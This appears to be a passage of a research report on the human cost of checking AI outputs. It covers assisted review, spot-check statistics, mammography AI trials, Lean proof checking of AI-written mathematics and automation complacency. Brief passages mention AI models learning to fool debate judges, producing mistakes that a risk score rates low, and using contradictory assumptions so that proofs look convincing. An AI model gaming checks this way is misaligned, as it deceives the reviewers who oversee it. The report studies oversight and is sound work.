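| Time per requirement | 49 seconds | 37 seconds |
| Time per case | 5.8 minutes | 4.3 minutes |

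With the assistant, students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and needed 25.9% less time. Both differences are statistically significant. The assistant alone was right about 93% of the time, and having a student check its recommendations added only about one percentage point, which may be due to chance. The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they also accepted some that students without it would probably have avoided.

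The assistant saved time mostly on searching. Checking the date of the last payment and the deadline for suing requires looking through several documents, and the assistant cut the time this took by 34%. It saved only 7% on checking whether the file contained proof that the debtor had agreed to the debt, which is usually in one place.

Even with the assistant, the students took slightly longer per case than court staff, who check more than a dozen requirements in about four minutes. Staff have far more experience, but they also missed defects that the students would have caught. If the assistant saved staff the same share of their time, they would gain about a minute per case, or around 500 hours a year. The court might not keep those hours, because several judges are already considering a stricter reading of the rules on evidence, which would make each review longer.

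The assistant also needed preparation. Research assistants reviewed each of the 188 cases three times to establish the right answers, at about 14 minutes per review. This took about 133 hours, not counting the work of lawyers and programmers. If each case took 90 seconds less, as in the experiment, the court would recover those hours after about 5,300 cases, or roughly two months of requests.

### Where help saves time or catches more

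The table sorts the experiments by what assistance changed. For *Confirmation bias*, it shows the second study.

| Effect of help | Experiment | Accuracy or faults found | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher accuracy | Saunders and colleagues, finding faults | Planted flaws found rose from 27% to 45% | About the same |
| Higher accuracy | McAleese and colleagues, short programs | More complete reviews, more invented bugs | Not compared |
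| Higher accuracy | Jain and colleagues, quotations only | Rose from 69.3% to 73.3%, until raters had more practice | Unclear |
| Less time | Irons and colleagues, retrieved passages | About the same | Faster |
| Less time | Irons and colleagues, AI explanations | More wrong answers missed | Faster |
| Both | Worledge and colleagues | Rose by 5.3 percentage points | 25.9% less |
| Neither | *Confirmation bias* | 73% with the list, 74% without | About 20 minutes in both groups |
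| Neither | McAleese and colleagues, contest problems | No significant change | Up to 20 minutes |

Help seems to work best when it leads people to evidence that settles the question. A reviewer can confirm the date of a payment by reading one quoted line, but no single line shows that a contest program is correct or that a legal argument holds, so the reviewer has to work through the problem or trust the AI. Worledge and colleagues cite an earlier legal experiment with a similar pattern. Highlighting the important parts of a complaint cut law students' time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality.

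Saunders and colleagues found that model-written critiques helped labellers list more faults in answers. They also tried critiques on a task in which labellers compared answers. Labellers worked faster with critiques on this task, but any gain in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance.

None of these experiments shows what happens after months of daily use. The law students used their assistant in a single four-hour session, when they had reason to be careful and little experience of it being right. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study with the Los Angeles court, which could show whether staff keep opening the quoted pages once they learn that the recommendations are usually correct.

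## Spot-checking and risk-based selection

The law students who reviewed default judgments with an AI assistant still opened every file. A court that read only one file in twenty would cut its reading time by 95% without any assistant, but it would have to infer the quality of the other nineteen.

Random checks show how common faults are, while checks of the outputs that a model scores as riskiest find more faults per hour.

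### What random checks can find

Suppose a share p of all outputs is faulty, and a person who checks a faulty output has a chance d of catching the fault. A check of one random output then finds a fault with probability p·d and finds nothing with probability 1 − p·d. If the checks are independent, all n of them find nothing with probability (1 − p·d)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one fault is therefore

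1 − (1 − p·d)ⁿ

The table gives this chance for two fault rates.

| Random checks | 1 in 100 faulty, d = 1 | 1 in 100 faulty, d = 0.5 | 1 in 1,000 faulty, d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 39% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 95% |

A team that reads 100 outputs will probably notice a fault that affects one in 100. If the fault affects one in 1,000, the team will usually see nothing wrong and may conclude that the system is reliable.

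### What a clean sample proves

When n checks find nothing, some outputs may still be faulty. To put a limit on how many, statisticians look for the fault rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p·d)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p·d) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p·d is small, ln(1 − p·d) is close to −p·d, so n·p·d ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3 / (n·d)

This is the 95% upper bound on the fault rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the version with d = 1 to surgeons who reported a series of operations without complications. After 100 such operations, a surgeon can rule out only complication rates above 3%.

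To show that fewer than one output in 1,000 is faulty, reviewers need to check about 3,000 outputs and find no faults. At 20 minutes per output, this takes 1,000 hours, or half a working year. If the checks catch only half the faults, reviewers need to check 6,000 outputs, which takes 2,000 hours.

Even these figures are optimistic, because a good system can easily fail the test. If one output in 2,000 is faulty, half the permitted rate, 3,000 perfect checks have only a 22% chance of finding no faults. Once checkers find one fault, the bound rises to about 4.7 / (n·d), and they need about 4,700 checks instead of 3,000.

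It is also hard to know d, the probability that a checker notices a fault, because a careless checker and a careful one can both report a clean sample. If d is 0.1, then 3,000 clean checks show only that fewer than one output in 100 is faulty. Developers can estimate d by planting faults, but d may fall later, when checkers have a lot to read and rarely find anything.

Random sampling saves the most work when there are many outputs. A company that produces 100,000 a year would need about 33,000 hours to check them all, so checking a sample of 3,000 instead saves 97% of the work. The same sample would be enough to estimate the fault rate if the company produced a million. But sampling only estimates the fault rate, and faulty outputs outside the sample go out unrepaired. If one output in 1,000 is faulty, that means about 100 a year in the first case and 1,000 in the second.

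### Rare and costly faults

The rarer a fault has to be, the more checks people need to show that it is rare enough. Suppose a company accepts an average loss of $1 per report from uncaught faults. If a fault costs $100, the company can tolerate one faulty report in 100, and 300 clean checks, which take 100 hours, are enough to show that it meets that limit. If a fault costs $100,000, the company can tolerate only one in 100,000 and needs 300,000 clean checks, which would take 50 working years. If it produces 50,000 reports a year, it would do better to read them all.

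Sampling saves little work when a small batch contains very few faulty reports. If one report in a batch of 1,000 is faulty, people have to read 950 of them for a 95% chance of including it, which saves only 5% of the work.

Engineers met this limit long before they had AI agents to check. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded that measuring the reliability of such software with standard statistical methods would require exorbitant amounts of testing. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock of RAND, a research organisation, calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries.

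*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports a RAND figure that follows directly from the formula. A car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it causes no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. That distance is 3 divided by the death rate. A fatal crash is obvious, so d is 1 and nobody has to review the uneventful miles. By contrast, a person has to spend time looking for hidden mistakes in a report, even if there are none.

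### When a sample goes out of date

A clean sample is evidence only about the kind of outputs it came from. A new model may make different mistakes, and people may be worse at spotting them, so both the fault rate (p) and the chance that a reviewer catches a fault (d) can change. A company that has to show a fault rate below one in 1,000 and switches models every three months needs at least 4,000 hours of checks a year, or two full-time reviewers.

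The task can also change while the model stays the same. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google system that reads mammograms (breast X-rays). The system recommends recalling a woman for further tests if its suspicion score exceeds a threshold, which the researchers first set using data from 2016.

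When the researchers ran the system alongside normal care at two London screening services in 2023, it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. After about two weeks, the researchers raised the threshold, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. In the older data, a newer scanner from the same manufacturer had already raised the system's recall rate from 6.3% to 10.9%.

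Kelly and colleagues noticed the problem quickly because they could count recalls straight away. A change in the share of missed cancers would have been much harder to detect. The London test included only 73 cancers among 9,266 screenings, and the weekly results varied widely.

### Reading the riskiest outputs

Reviewers who check outputs at random spend most of their time on ones that are fine. In risk-based selection, a model ranks the outputs by risk and people check the riskiest first. OpenAI did something similar when it used CriticGPT to choose which answers people should recheck.

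Suppose a company produces 10,000 reports, 100 of which are faulty. Checkers read the 1,000 reports with the highest risk scores, which takes 333 hours at 20 minutes each, and find 80 faulty ones. If they had picked 1,000 reports at random, they would have found about ten.

Twenty faulty reports remain among the 9,000 that nobody read. The checkers can't tell this from the 80 they found, because they could also have found 80 if the ranking had missed 500. To estimate how many faulty reports the ranking missed, they also have to read a random sample of the low-risk reports.

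If reviewers read 300 of the 9,000 low-risk reports, which takes another 100 hours, they have about an even chance of finding no faulty ones. If they find none, they can conclude only that at most 1% of the low-risk reports are faulty, which allows for 90 misses. Reading 900 would nearly double their total work and turn up two faulty reports on average. If they find two, they could conclude that the ranking missed between a handful and about 70.

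Checks of the low-risk group find little, but they are still worth doing because the model that assigns the scores may have the same blind spots as the model that wrote the reports, as model graders often do. Faults that both models miss would end up in that group.

Results from Norway show how much people can underestimate misses. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, studied Transpara, a commercial system that gives each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. They ran it on 117,709 examinations that two radiologists had already read. The radiologists had found 737 cancers, and another 200 were discovered within the next two years.

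The table shows where the 937 cancers were in the older of the two versions they tested.

| Risk score | Examinations | Cancers | Share that radiologists had found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 80,136 | 93 | 34% |
| 8–9 | 25,637 | 112 | 56% |
| 10 | 11,963 | 732 | 88% |

The ranking is very good, with about a tenth of the examinations containing 78% of the cancers. But the radiologists had found only a third of the cancers in the low-risk group. Some of the others may not have been visible, or even present, at the time. Still, assuming that people catch 88% of cancers at every score would give an estimate of 36 cancers in the low-risk group instead of 93. People who sample low-risk outputs therefore need to measure d separately for those outputs.

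An update to the system also changed which cancers it ranked highly. The newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found, up from 87.1%. Among cancers that were diagnosed later, the share barely changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%. Although the new version was better overall, 35 cancers dropped out of the top group. A programme that had estimated its misses with the old version would have to estimate them again.

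### A trial with 106,000 women

The best evidence that risk-based selection can save human time comes from a randomised trial in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers assigned 105,934 women to standard reading or to AI-supported reading with the older version of Transpara.

In the AI-supported group, examinations with scores from 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those with a score of 10 went to two. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 and above the system also marked suspicious areas. They were supposed to read the images without the marks before looking at them. In both groups, radiologists could refer a difficult case to a meeting where two radiologists reviewed it again.

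*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues), the interim report on the first 80,000 women, reports 46,345 readings with AI support and 83,231 without, a reduction of 44.3%. The reduction for the full trial was 44.2%, according to *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The table gives an approximate breakdown of the full trial's readings, counting each meeting as two readings.

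| | Standard reading | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| First readings | 52,900 | 53,000 |
| Second readings | 52,900 | 4,200 |
| Readings at meetings | 3,900 | 4,000 |
| Total | 109,700 | 61,200 |

The whole saving comes from second readings. A radiologist still looked at every woman's mammogram.

Screening quality did not fall with AI support. Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI-supported group and 262 in the group with standard double reading, with almost the same number of false alarms (772 and 765). To find out what each method had missed, the researchers waited for interval cancers, which are found between screenings or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI support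 and 73.8% without.

Interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI-supported group, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. This difference could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. But the researchers had decided in advance that up to 20% more would be acceptable, so the trial met its standard for equal quality. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion* that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis (detecting cancers that would never have caused harm).

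The trial also counted readings rather than minutes. Lång and colleagues estimate that the interim saving would amount to 4.6 months of one radiologist's work if a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour, or one every 72 seconds. Readings in the AI-supported group would have to average 129 seconds to cancel the saving. That seems unlikely, but a radiologist who reads alone and has AI marks to consider may well take somewhat longer than 72 seconds.

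Difficult cases take longer too. Kelly and colleagues simulated a British workflow in which AI replaces the second reader and people settle disagreements. Ordinary human readings fell by 46%, but readings to settle disagreements rose by 60%. Total reading time fell by only 32%, because their estimate effectively counts each reading that settles a disagreement as five ordinary ones. If readings at meetings in Sweden also took five times as long, the saving there would be about 38%.

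Other set-ups may save no human labour. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* tested AI as the sole decision-maker in a screening programme. Setting separate thresholds for each type of scanner cut the number of flagged cases by nearly a third, but at least twice as many cases would still have gone to a meeting as under the existing system with two readers. The AI also performed worse overall than that system.

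None of these counts include the work of preparing the system. Transpara's developers used more than 200,000 examinations to train and test it, including over 10,000 cancers that doctors had confirmed by biopsy. Much of this work was a by-product of medical care, so the developers didn't have to pay for all of it. Lång and colleagues say clinics would also have to keep monitoring the system's performance.

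### Which conditions hold for AI agents

The Swedish trial saved readings because each mammogram would normally have had two. If one radiologist had normally read each mammogram, as is usual in the United States, the trial's method would have increased readings by about 8%, not counting meetings. Most AI-written work gets at most one human review. A company with one reviewer per output can save time with risk scores only if it leaves some outputs unread, as teams do when they merge code without human review. The trial did not test leaving mammograms unread.

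The interim results suggest that skipping the 30,464 examinations with scores from 1 to 7 would have removed about two-thirds of the remaining readings and missed six of the 244 cancers found in the AI-supported group. At 50 examinations an hour, radiologists spent about 100 hours on these low-risk examinations for each cancer they found, compared with about half an hour for examinations with a score of 10, even though those were read twice.

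The clinic would then have missed those six cancers and had trouble noticing if there were more. If it kept reading a random tenth of the low-risk examinations, it would have a 55% chance of finding no cancer in 3,046 readings, and finding none would be compatible with up to 30 detectable cancers in the low-risk group. A clinic might accept six missed cancers in 40,000 women but not 30.

The task was also unusually stable. Every examination involved the same question about a few standard images, all from one type of scanner, and the researchers used one version of the AI throughout. A coding agent, by contrast, might fix a typo and redesign a login system on the same day. Past results are weak evidence of whether a risk score will work on a new kind of task, and companies often replace the underlying model within months.

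Above all, the researchers could later find out which cancers everyone had missed. An undetected cancer usually causes symptoms eventually, and then a pathologist confirms it and a national health system records it, however well or badly anyone checked the mammogram. Some faults in AI work also become obvious without checking, such as when a program crashes or a payment bounces. But a security hole may stay hidden until someone exploits it, and a wrong conclusion in a market analysis may never be discovered. Even when a fault is discovered, someone has to trace it back to the output that caused it.

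This evidence takes time to collect. The final results of the Swedish trial came out in January 2026, more than three years after the last woman joined, and a newer version of Transpara had been available to clinics since December 2024. The researchers kept the mammograms, so they can run new versions on them and compare the scores with the known outcomes. Developers can do the same with an AI that scores existing work, but a new agent produces new work that people have to judge.

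Two further differences make AI agents harder to sample. The number of women due for screening doesn't rise when reading takes less labour, so the trial didn't have to deal with a growing volume of work to check. Tumours also don't adapt to the risk score, whereas an agent in training can learn to make mistakes that score low, much as the models in the debate experiments learned to fool their judges.

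Routine office work comes closest to the Swedish conditions. An agent that enters supplier invoices does the same task thousands of times, and suppliers complain when they receive too little. A company that already has two people approve each invoice could keep the second approval for a random share of low-risk invoices, drop it for the rest, and compare the errors that surface in each group. Suppliers who receive too much are less likely to complain, so someone would still have to look for overpayments.

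## Proofs and tests that a computer checks

Spot-checkers leave most outputs unread and have to accept that some faults get through. A proof checker is a program that checks every step of a formal proof, so people can rely on the conclusion without reading the steps. It works only for things that someone can state in exact mathematical terms, such as theorems and certain properties of software.

### How a proof checker works

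Among mathematicians, the most popular proof checker is Lean, as Taylor notes in *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026). An author writes definitions, a statement and a proof in Lean's own programming language. For the fact that two even numbers add up to an even number, these would be:

1. Definition: a number is even if it equals 2k for some whole number k.
2. Statement: if a and b are even, then a + b is even.
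3. Proof: write a = 2k and b = 2m. Then a + b = 2k + 2m = 2(k + m), which is twice a whole number.

A small part of Lean, called the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. If the author had written 2(k × m) at the end, the kernel would have rejected the proof. Lecture notes from MIT describe the kernel as the only component that people have to trust. The kernel applies the same rules whether a mathematician or a language model wrote the proof.

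Kleppmann argues in *Prediction* (2025) that proofs suit language models especially well, because the checker rejects any nonsense a model invents and the model has to try again. Failed attempts add nothing to the formula for human hours, because machines do the checks and the repairs. A longer proof needs more computer time, but nobody has to read the extra lines.

### What people still have to read

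The kernel can't check whether the author has stated the right theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog about Lean, gives an example. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is at least 3. The obvious way to write this in Lean is wrong, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

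That mistake would be noticed quickly, because it makes the statement false and nobody can prove it. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous. Suppose an author assumes that some number is both greater than 5 and less than 3. No such number exists, so any conclusion about it follows, and the kernel will accept the proof even though the theorem applies to no number. Rute (2025) mentions contradictory assumptions as one way an AI-written proof can look convincing when it isn't, though he had rarely seen such tricks.

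People also have to read the definitions behind the statement. Many are in Mathlib, a shared library that human experts have checked, but newer areas of mathematics need new ones. At the time of the Xena post, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. At 500 lines an hour, reading them would take more than 20 hours, and mathematical definitions probably take longer to read than ordinary code.

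The company Axiom has a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups. He considers the proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a wrong definition would usually make the theorem false, as in the Fermat example. But the proof is weaker evidence against mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove.

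Finally, people have to know what the proof assumes. Lean has three standard axioms, or basic assumptions, and an author can add others. Rute thinks each addition makes a proof twice as hard to trust. A program called Comparator does much of this checking. According to Lean's documentation, a person supplies one file with the intended statement and a list of permitted axioms. Comparator then confirms that the proof, which may be millions of lines long, proves that statement and uses only those axioms.

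### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof, which he had found with Claude, consisted of 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Reading it at 500 lines an hour would take 34,000 hours, or 17 working years.

Lean's community certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four conditions.

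| Condition | How people confirmed it |
|---|---|
| The statement is correct | Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the version in Mathlib |
| The code compiles | Dozens of people compiled it on their own machines |
| The code proves that statement | Two independent programs compared it with a separate file containing only the statement |
| The proof is valid | Several checkers, some by outside programmers, accepted it |

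The Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis is one line of code, so a specialist can read it in minutes. It depends on a formal definition of the zeta function, which mathematicians had prepared well before the proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that supplied the theory and the statement. Anyone proving the hypothesis in Lean could have used this work.

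The remaining checks took mostly computer time. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that one independent checker checked the proof in 28 minutes and another in just over three minutes, both on large machines. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By 22:05 UTC on the day of the release, he had compiled every file and both checkers had accepted the proof.

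People still had to interpret some results. Older versions of two checkers couldn't process the proof because they didn't support one type of definition in it. Five files also exceeded another checker's default step limit and passed once Sutherland raised it. Someone had to know the software well enough to see that neither result meant the proof was wrong.

Using several checkers helps because the kernel is itself a program and can have bugs. Buzzard notes that Lean had a bug that affected the validity of proofs. Two of the checkers come with proofs that they can't accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is consistent.

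The community's certificate doesn't record how many hours the work took. If 50 people had spent four hours each, the total would be 200 hours, or 0.6% of the time needed to read the proof. Much of the work was repetition, which made the result more trustworthy, though not all of it was necessary.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, also written with Claude. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports checks of both versions. The shorter one had passed every check by the next day, including a five-hour run of Comparator with six kernels. Its theorem statements were identical to the originals, so nobody had to vet them again.

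The new version was more than 200 times shorter, but it saved little human checking time because people hadn't read the long one either. The shorter version should help people who want to know why the hypothesis is true. Rubinstein has been writing an explanation with the help of three AI systems. On 22 November it was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen unproved hypotheses for a central part of the argument. Mathematicians may take years to understand the proof, but they don't need to understand it to know that it is correct.

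### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 required more human checking. It contained 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company withdrew three the next day. A wrong sign broke a step in one, and the other two depended on a construction with the same flaw.

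About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did. Lean's kernel would have rejected a proof that depended on the wrong sign. OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts, as the Chinese news site 金融界 reports in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). Some of the changes repaired proofs, while others corrected statements or clarified assumptions.

That leaves about 400 manuscripts without code. If each took twelve hours to review, as a paper does at the NeurIPS conference, people would need 4,800 hours, which is more than two years of full-time work for one person. Research mathematics often takes longer to review.

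Manuscripts with code need less work, but someone still has to compare the code with the paper. Buzzard found that the Lean code for about 38 of 290 theorems doesn't state the paper's main result. One manuscript has a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI hadn't said that the code covered every main theorem. At half an hour each, comparing all 290 statements with the papers would take 145 hours.

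In December, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which rules out certain unusual versions of the four-dimensional sphere. Lean accepted a proof that one such sphere exists, which is enough to refute the conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the accompanying papers also state that there are infinitely many. The checked proof of a single example does not confirm that result.

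A committee of five outside experts reviewed another OpenAI result, a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. OpenAI released the proof in October 2026, and the committee accepted it in November. The committee also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier human work behind the proof. A proof checker could not have detected this problem, and no program can decide whether a formal definition of a physical theory matches what physicists mean by it.

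Mathlib makes such judgements reusable. Once experts agree on a definition, later proofs can build on it without experts having to judge it again. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large effort to translate mathematics into Lean but worry about calls to do it as fast as possible. They think that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. If an AI-written library contains a wrong definition, people may have to recheck every theorem that uses it.

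### Proofs about software

The same method works for programs. An author writes a specification, an exact description of what the program must do, and a machine checks a proof that the program meets it. Before AI could write such proofs, this was extremely laborious. According to Kleppmann, verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of code, took 20 person-years, which works out to more than four and a half hours per line.

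Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a few weeks of work with its partner Theorem on 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many unusual inputs and watch for crashes. For 239 of these tests, Claude proved that no input under 64 megabytes could cause a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

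Testing could not establish this, because there are about 10²⁴ possible inputs of just ten bytes, and trying them all at a billion per second would take nearly 40 million years.

Reusing the fuzz tests also saved people much of the work of writing specifications. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that software converted the tests into formal specifications. Claude's proofs came to about 180 million lines, which would take a person 180 working years to read at 500 lines an hour.

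EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the guarantees have strict limits. They apply to particular ways of calling each library, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. Each program does one thing at a time and has a fixed amount of memory. The proofs don't rule out other bugs, so an image library could satisfy the specification and still swap red and green in every picture.

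The comparison with seL4 makes the new method look better than it is, because the seL4 team proved that the kernel does what its specification describes, which is a much stronger result than the absence of crashes. Claude also had to fix bugs in some libraries before it could prove anything about them. In those cases, the proof covers the repaired version, and the maintainers have to review the repair before users benefit.

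Most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, not RISC-V. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a proof about a complete program on x86. The proof assumes a specific processor and that Linux never refuses certain requests for memory. The proven statement also allows the program to crash or get stuck while starting up. Someone told only that the program was "verified end to end" could easily miss these limits.

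Leip distinguishes between parts that people check once, such as the proof checker and the model of the processor, and statements that they have to check for every program. Developers can spread the work of checking the shared parts over thousands of programs. The work of checking statements grows with the number of programs, although a statement is usually much shorter than its proof.

### Why passing tests is weaker evidence

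A test shows that a program works on the inputs someone tried. Suppose a program treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. It passes tests for 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026 but gets 2100 wrong. An attempt to prove that it follows the full calendar rule would fail and expose the mistake. For this reason, *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* argues that developers should judge coding agents partly by proofs, and it tries the idea on bugs from real projects.

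Tests can also leave out things that matter to maintainers. In early 2026, METR asked open-source maintainers to review AI-written changes that had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes. The agents that wrote them dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to respond to comments, so current agents working with a reviewer should do better.

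Proofs can rule out failures on untested inputs, but a change may meet its specification and still be badly organised or hard to modify later. Reviewers would still have to read the code for such faults even if every property in the specification were proved.

### How much human work is left

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing specifications and choosing models and assumptions. They work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells this kind of expertise, but their example is good. Boris Cherny of Anthropic used a couple of short prompts to have Claude describe a piece of software formally, and got 16 pull requests fixing bugs. This is a very efficient way to find bugs, but it doesn't show that the software is correct, because a model that chooses its own specification may leave out something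 the users need.

The seL4 team reported that writing the kernel's abstract specification took about four person-months, a sixtieth of the 20 person-years spent on the proof. If AI had written the whole proof, most of the human work would have disappeared. However, specialists who knew the kernel well wrote the specification, and the four-month figure doesn't show how long an outsider would need to check that it was right.

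For ordinary software, the time saved depends on how often people can reuse a specification. Suppose a 10,000-line library takes 20 hours to read, and its specification takes eight hours to write and check. If an agent rewrites the library ten times, reading every version takes 200 hours, while one specification covers them all. If each later version adds features that need two more hours of specification, the specifications take 26 hours in total. For a 500-line script used once, reading takes an hour, so even a two-hour specification would waste time.

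These savings apply only to the properties in the specification, since a person who reads the code may notice other problems. They also depend on people checking specifications carefully. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, notes that projects such as seL4 still had bugs after extensive expert review. He guesses that AI may have increased the volume of "formally verified" software a thousandfold. If each new program took a sixtieth of the human hours it once did, a thousand times as many programs would still take about 17 times as many hours in total.

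Some software has no exact standard that it can be proved to meet. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to the car's seat. Seat designers have guidelines and customers' preferences, but no formula. Most reports that companies now ask AI to write also lack an exact standard. A program could check the arithmetic in a market analysis, but someone would have to read the analysis to decide whether its conclusions make sense.

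## How attention fails when people check reliable machines

A timesheet shows the same hour whether someone checking that a market analysis makes sense studies it or skims it. The formulas for spot-checks treat d, the checker's chance of catching a fault, as constant. Experiments since the 1940s suggest that d falls when faults are rare, when a machine has usually been right and when the checker has other work to do. If d drops from 0.8 to 0.4, an hour of checking catches half as many faults.

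### The ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, studied people who supervise automatic control systems in industrial plants. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she observes that designers automate whatever they can and leave people with the rest, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails. This work can be harder than the job it replaced.

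Even highly motivated people, she writes, can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An automatic alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Plants often made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. A reviewer can tick boxes on a checklist just as inattentively.

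Her half-hour limit comes from the psychologist Norman Mackworth, whose own figures show that attention declined but didn't collapse. People in his experiments watched a pointer move around a dial and reported when it occasionally made a double jump. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second.

Bainbridge's other argument applies more directly to AI. A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. The operator can't work through them in time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If people need to follow the details, the computer has to use methods and a speed they can follow, even when this is less efficient.

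Checkers also lose the knowledge they need. Operators at the time had learned their skills by running plants by hand, and Bainbridge doubted that the next generation would have those skills. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. This training is preparation work that recurs for as long as the system runs.

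### Complacency and bias

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed later experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). Automation complacency means monitoring a machine less closely when it is usually right. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. This bias leads people to accept wrong advice and to overlook problems that the machine doesn't flag. Parasuraman and Manzey trace both complacency and bias to how people divide their attention.

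Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh measured complacency in 1993. Participants used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunctions the system missed.

Participants whose system caught the same share of malfunctions throughout noticed only 33% of the ones it missed. Those whose system alternated between high and low reliability every ten minutes noticed 82%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, participants only had to monitor the gauges, and they caught nearly all the malfunctions the system missed, whether or not its reliability varied.

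People who supervise a coding agent while writing their own code, or watch several agents at once, are closer to the participants who were steering. An hour of checking done alongside other work may therefore be worth much less than an hour set aside for it. According to Parasuraman and Manzey, practice alone doesn't overcome complacency, and experts are prone to it too.

### Rare faults are easier to miss

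People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with a task modelled on airport baggage screening, in which people looked for tools among other objects on a cluttered background. The table shows how many faults reviewers would miss in 1,000 AI outputs if they missed them at the same rates as the people in the study.

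| Share of items with a target | Targets missed | Faults caught in 1,000 outputs | Faults missed | Checks per fault caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 465 | 35 | 2 |
| 10% | 16% | 84 | 16 | 12 |
| 1% | 30% | 7 | 3 | 143 |

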